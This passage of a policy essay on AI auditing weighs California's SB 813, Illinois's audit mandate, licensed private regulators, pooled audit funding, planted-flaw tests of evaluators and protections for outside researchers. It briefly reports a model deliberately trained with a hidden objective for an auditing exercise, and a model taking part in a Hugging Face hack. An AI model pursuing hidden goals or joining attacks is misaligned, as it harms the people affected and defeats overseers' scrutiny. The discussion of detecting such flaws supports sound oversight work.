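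SB 813 lets an auditor accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses if the fee doesn't depend on the result. This stops the company from paying more for a favorable result, but it leaves r almost unchanged because the company can still hire a different auditor next year. Approved auditors must report annually on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. The law doesn't require them to publish their findings, so it gives outsiders little help in identifying a bad auditor.

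A 2025 version of AB 1405 went further on conflicts of interest. According to Plural, a legislation tracker, it barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Rules like these lower V, which includes the chance of a well-paid job with the client. They would also shrink the supply of auditors, because many of the experts in this field have worked for the developers.

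The main objection is that approval comes too early. BSA, a trade group for software companies, called a state framework for verifiers "premature". BSA has an interest in lighter rules, but CDT, a digital rights group that sees benefits in outside assessment, also considers it very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they should (*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, 2026). A state can more easily check whether an auditor discloses its income than whether its tests are good.

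### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a more ambitious form of licensing. A government would set a target outcome, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, including their own AI tools. The government would audit them and could withdraw their licences. Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

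In the softening model, the government audits in Hadfield and Clark's proposal raise q, and the threat of losing a licence raises L. But r could stay high because the company still chooses its regulator. Under Gujarat's old system, factories had to hire a certified private auditor, and competition for their business led auditors to sell them cheap, false reports. Hadfield and Clark's proposal therefore depends on the government checking the regulators' results, as Gujarat's board failed to do with its auditors.

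How the government pays regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market as a game between AI companies and private regulators. It warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adapt to how hard the regulators looked and the regulators would lose their reason to improve. It recommends paying them steadily and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. It also raises the question of whether new private regulators could avoid being bought by AI companies. These results come from a model, and nobody has yet tried the full scheme on AI.

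American lawmakers have adopted weaker versions, with encouragement from Fathom, which says it takes no corporate donations. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026 and that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme. In July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a market of verifiers for frontier models (Fathom, 2026).

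California's SB 813 also grew out of this idea, but it lost two central parts. Amendments in August 2026 removed the state commission and the instruction to develop minimum standards, according to BSA, and made clear that no company has to hire a verifier. The state will still license verifiers, but it won't set the outcomes they check for. In November, Newsom published a plan to carry out the new laws, which Fathom welcomed.

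An earlier version of SB 813 offered companies some protection from lawsuits if they volunteered for certification, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). That might have attracted more customers, but the companies most worried about lawsuits would have had the most to gain, which can lead to adverse selection. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant but "not conclusive" in a case about harm from AI.

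Illinois instead made audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law of 6 July 2026 as the first in any state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows in a second stage, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under a mandate, developers can no longer choose whether to be audited, which is the choice that causes adverse selection. But they still hire the auditors, who therefore still want to be rehired.

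### Paying auditors from a common fund

Developers could instead pay a levy into a fund that chooses and pays the auditors. An auditor's fee would no longer depend on pleasing a particular developer, so r would fall. The Gujarat experiment supports this, but only in combination with random assignment and re-checks. If the fund paid auditors but didn't assign them, each developer could pick the most lenient one and have its competitors share the cost.

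A fund could also pay for resources that evaluators now accept from the companies they investigate. According to an article on a California State Senate website, METR studied the Hugging Face hack with free OpenAI credits, and the model it used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. With money from such a fund, METR could have paid to have a competitor's model read the transcripts, although it would still have needed OpenAI's permission to do so.

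The difficulty is deciding who runs the fund. If developers run it, they keep their influence as a group. If a government runs it, officials could steer work away from auditors whose conclusions they dislike, much as NewsGuard accuses the FTC of steering business away from its ratings. A board with fixed terms and a published method of assignment would reduce both risks. Neither SB 813 nor the White House accord creates such a fund.

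### Testing the evaluators

The most direct way to raise q is to give evaluators known-answer tests. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman that proposes secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. In an AI audit, a government institute could plant flaws in copies of a model, or gaps in safety logs, and count how many each evaluator finds. It would also need to include clean copies to count false alarms.

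Even a test with only ten planted flaws could identify a poor evaluator. An evaluator that catches 90% of flaws will find at least eight of the ten about 93% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time for one that catches half.

In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had only the access an outside customer would have, failed. This suggests that such tests are practical and can show how much access an evaluator needs.

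However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and evaluators could learn to recognise the kinds that testers tend to plant. A good score would be better evidence of competence than of honesty, because an evaluator that knows it is being tested has every reason to report what it finds, but may be tempted not to when a client is paying. Surprise re-checks of real audits, as in Gujarat, test both competence and honesty.

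Under SB 813, applicants describe their proposed benchmarks and methods but don't have to pass a test. The state agency could add one when it writes the criteria.

### Protecting researchers nobody invited

Outsiders raise q without needing a contract, and they found many of the failures in the trust and safety cases. Edelman found the same pattern at TRUSTe, where proof of members' violations had come from outside complaints and never from TRUSTe's own monitoring. TRUSTe reported that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had required a member to change anything.

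Software security offers a precedent for the safe harbors that speakers at the Stanford workshop wanted. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, though. It was also written for security flaws, and an AI researcher might be studying bias or dangerous advice instead.

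Developers reasonably object that a broad exemption would give criminals an excuse, because a researcher who repeatedly asks a model how to make a pathogen looks just like a criminal. Protection could depend on conditions, such as registering in advance, avoiding harm to users and telling the developer before publishing.

Researchers also need protection when they publish their results. DoubleVerify sued Adalytics over what it published, not over how it collected the data. Researchers in that position need courts to dismiss weak defamation claims before legal fees force them to settle. Many American states have laws for this purpose, but they vary in strength. SB 813 does not protect uninvited testers. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have protected whistleblowers only if they worked for the auditors.

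### Making auditors pay for false reports

Edelman argued that a certifier should be liable when it carelessly vouches for an untrustworthy company. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its seal at all, so its L was close to zero. The FTC's $200,000 penalty didn't raise it much, because it came to less than $200 for each of the more than 1,000 reviews TRUSTe skipped, while a single member could pay nearly $8,000 a year.

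But heavy liability could discourage auditors from giving clear opinions. Albert suspects that fear of liability already leads DSA auditors to withhold conclusions. Small evaluators such as METR might stop offering opinions, and the large accounting firms that could bear the risk might write reports too cautious to be useful.

Gujarat's bonus suggests a cheaper approach. The gap between the best and worst pay was only 17,500 rupees per audit, but auditors knew that the colleges would keep checking a fifth of their readings. AI auditors could likewise leave part of their fee with a third party and lose it if a re-check found serious mistakes. If careless auditors are likely to lose the money, even a modest sum may deter them better than a ruinous penalty that is almost never imposed.

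SB 813 leaves auditors' liability for false reports to ordinary law. The clearest new risk the bill creates for them is losing state approval, and the agency has until 2028 to write the procedure for revoking approval.
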